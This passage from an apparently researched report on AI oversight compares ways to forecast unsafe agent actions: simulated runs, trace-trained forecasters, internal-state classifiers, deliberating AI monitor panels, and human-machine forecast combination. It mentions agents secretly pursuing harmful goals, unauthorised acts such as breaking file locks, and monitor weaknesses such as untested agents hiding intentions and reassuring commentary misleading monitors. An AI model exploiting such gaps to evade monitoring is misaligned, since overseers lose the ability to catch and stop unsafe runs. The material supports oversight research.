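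Simulating agents is harder because each action depends on files and services that keep changing. The researchers used 120,000 coding transcripts from OpenAI's staff and had a second AI model supply the tool results. This model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of online services. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the second model had none of these resources. A team could use the same method to continue its stopped runs safely.

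OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The company leaves rare, severe acts to adversarial testing and other targeted methods. The simulation also gives every run in a category the same probability, so an overseer can use that probability as a base rate but not to decide which runs to stop.

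### Forecasting from one transcript

Software can also learn to forecast from a single run. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran small reasoning models ten times on each prompt and recorded how often each answer recurred. They trained a copy of the model to read one reasoning trace, with its prompt and answer, and predict how often the model would repeat that answer. A second forecaster predicted how much the answer depended on each part of the prompt.

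The trained forecasters beat much larger models given the same traces. When the model under study was Qwen3.5-2B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured repetition was 0.74 for the trained forecaster, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.22 for GPT-5.4. For dependence on the prompt, the correlations were 0.65, 0.52 and 0.42.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the traces hold information that ordinary reading misses. Their tests on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, support this for repetition, where removing the trace lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32. For dependence on the prompt, removing it lowered the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.71. Some of the forecasters' advantage must also come from training on labelled examples from the model they were predicting, which the larger models had not done. On a new set of problems, without further training, the forecasters' correlation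 for repetition was between 0.01 and 0.24.

Rank correlation measures discrimination, so it does not show whether these forecasts were calibrated. None of them concerned an unsafe act, but the method would be fairly easy to apply to one. An organisation could rerun the agent repeatedly from many prefixes, count how often it breaks a file lock after each one, and train a forecaster on the counts. The organisation could then test whether human overseers predict the agent better than the forecaster does.

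Fayyazi and colleagues came closer to an overseer's task by forecasting unauthorised acts. Their classifier computes a weighted sum of the activity inside the agent's network just before the agent writes a tool call, using weights learned from earlier runs. They compared it with a word-count classifier, which gives more weight to words that are rare in other transcripts, and with an AI model that read the agent's reasoning. The table gives the AUC of each.

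| Violations compared with | Internal states | Word counts | AI model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other actions in the test | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| The agent's other actions on such tasks | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| The same action when permitted | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

A human overseer with an AUC of 0.90 over all these cases would look very good alone but would have scored lower than a method that counts words. The researchers compared cases only within the same agent model and task template, so no method got credit for recognising a risky kind of task. But the tasks came from only 24 templates, which probably made predicting from word counts easier than it would be on varied live work.

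Reading the text worked better than checking the agent's internal states in the hardest comparison, between a forbidden action and the same action when permitted, because the permission appeared in the transcript. The main advantage of the internal check here was speed. It took less than a tenth of a second, while the AI model took 33 seconds to read the reasoning. An organisation needs access to the agent's internal activity to use the check, and Fayyazi and colleagues did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from such a check.

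### AI monitors that confer

An organisation might replace its overseers with several AI models that discuss each run. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) gave 50 agent transcripts to three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 25 of the transcripts, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Each model rated how suspicious the agent's behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 10. The three models then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed on a rating. Afterwards, each gave a new rating of its own. Every transcript received 18 independent ratings and six group ratings.

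The researchers treated the ratings as probabilities and calculated Brier scores. The group ratings scored better than the independent ones on 19 of the 25 unsafe transcripts. The main analysis included only those 25, so a rater who always answered 10 would have had a perfect score. The researchers excluded the safe transcripts because their ratings left little room for improvement. The highest average for any safe transcript was 2.7 before discussion and 2.8 after it. Discussion therefore raised suspicion of the unsafe runs without obviously raising suspicion of the safe ones, but the researchers report no Brier score across all 50 transcripts.

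On two other tasks, counting disks in a jar and reviewing research papers, groups made of three copies of one model did no better than the average of their separate answers. Anyone building a panel of AI monitors as an alternative to human overseers should probably use models from different developers.

### AI against professional forecasters

AI systems now forecast world events nearly as well as the best human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

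On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for what happened. On a typical question, the programs had therefore gone from giving the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did to about 0.3% less. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. Adding weaker programs to the AI team made its forecasts much worse, and a team of all 274 programs lost by 12 points.

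Other comparisons had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), de Neufville counted five AI agents in the top ten of the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.

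Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly its performance declines on other kinds. Traditional questions are mostly about things like elections, company results and prices, whereas an overseer might have to predict an agent's next thirty tool calls from a transcript. An employer therefore can't assume that an AI forecaster will beat its overseers, but it has good reason to include one in the test.

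### What people add

A human overseer who forecasts less well than a machine can still improve the machine's forecasts. Suppose a machine flags 60 of 1,000 runs and 12 of those 60 are unsafe, the same results as overseer B. A human overseer also flags 60 runs, but only nine of them are unsafe.

| Who flagged the run | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
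| Only the machine | 46 | 8 | 17.4% |
| Only the overseer | 46 | 5 | 10.9% |
| Neither | 894 | 3 | 0.3% |

After recalibration, the machine's log score is 0.076 and the overseer's is 0.085. Using the share in each row as the forecast lowers the score to 0.066, 14% better than the machine alone. If the overseer had flagged 60 of the same runs as the machine, the combination would have scored no better than the machine.

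Overseers and machines usually give more than two different numbers, so a real test would fit

log-odds of an unsafe act = a + b × machine's log-odds + c × overseer's log-odds

on one batch of runs and score the result on another. The comparison should be with the machine's forecasts after the same kind of recalibration, or the overseer may get credit for correcting a fault that arithmetic could have fixed. The weight c looks like a natural measure of what the overseer adds, but it can be misleading. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, found that a weight of this kind was too noisy to rank forecasters. The improvement in score on new runs, with an interval from a bootstrap over tasks, is a better guide. In the example, most of the improvement depends on the five unsafe runs that only the overseer flagged, so the interval would be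 wide.

The improvement may also take more time than it saves. Reading all 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 167 hours. With the earlier coding agent, stopping five more unsafe runs would save 24 hours, but the 41 extra needless pauses would waste about eight. The reading would be worth the time only if each unsafe act wasted about 35 hours or more.

Reading only the 60 runs that the machine flagged would take the overseer ten hours and, at a 4% action threshold, would change no decisions, because the team should pause those runs whether or not the overseer agrees. This overseer is useful only for the runs that the machine passed, so an organisation that sends people only flagged runs would get no benefit from this overseer.

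#### Forecasters who have already seen a number

ForecastBench gives some idea of what happens when forecasters start from someone else's estimate. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current market price, which works as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who simply repeated that price would score 70.9 on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

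Dominus also tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was slightly harder to match than the one the forecasters had seen, which was ten days older. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by repeating the older price.

The superforecasters, who had also seen the market price, improved on it. On 57 market questions their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. One AI system beat the market by about as much, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 forecasters. The Vaticinus paper found that leading AI models added almost nothing to the market price, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. Both analyses of the superforecasters rely on a single round of human forecasts,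 so they are weak evidence that people add more than machines do. The same kind of comparison can be used for overseers who see a machine's forecast. The evaluator should report how much they improve on that forecast, because anyone can match its score by copying it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that independence matters most when the consensus forecast is wrong. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards expecting US interest rates to stop rising. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI system that follows market prices would have shifted with the markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and chose the example, but a similar case could easily arise in oversight if an agent's reassuring commentary misleads an AI forecaster.

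If an overseer sees a machine's forecast before giving their own, averaging the two can count the machine's forecast twice. Suppose the machine puts the chance of an unsafe act in a run at 2%, and an overseer who hasn't seen this would say 20%. Averaging the log-odds gives 6.7%, so a team that pauses runs above 4% would pause this one. If the overseer sees the machine's forecast first and says 5%, the average is 3.2% and the run continues.

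The overseer's information may still be recoverable. If overseers always move a share w of the way towards the machine, then

stated log-odds = w × machine's log-odds + (1 − w) × independent log-odds.

Here w is about 0.6. A regression that includes both the machine's forecast and the stated one can undo a constant shift like this, so the combined forecast would be as good as before. It can't do so if people move by different amounts on different runs, and if they copy the machine (w = 1), their own forecasts can't be recovered at all. The small models in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' study came close to complete copying. After they discussed the unsafe transcripts, 417 of their 447 new individual ratings were identical to the group's number.

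An employer can test how its own overseers respond to the machine's forecast by randomly assigning them to two groups. One group sees the machine's forecast before giving its own. The other records a private forecast, then sees the machine's and may revise. If the first group's forecasts improve the machine's by less than the second group's private forecasts do, seeing the machine's forecast first has removed information. The second group's revisions show whether the machine's forecast makes individual overseers more accurate. The test should include runs on which the machine was confidently wrong, because an independent reader could help most there. Until the employer has the results, it should collect the private forecast first, which takes a few seconds once someone has read the transcript.
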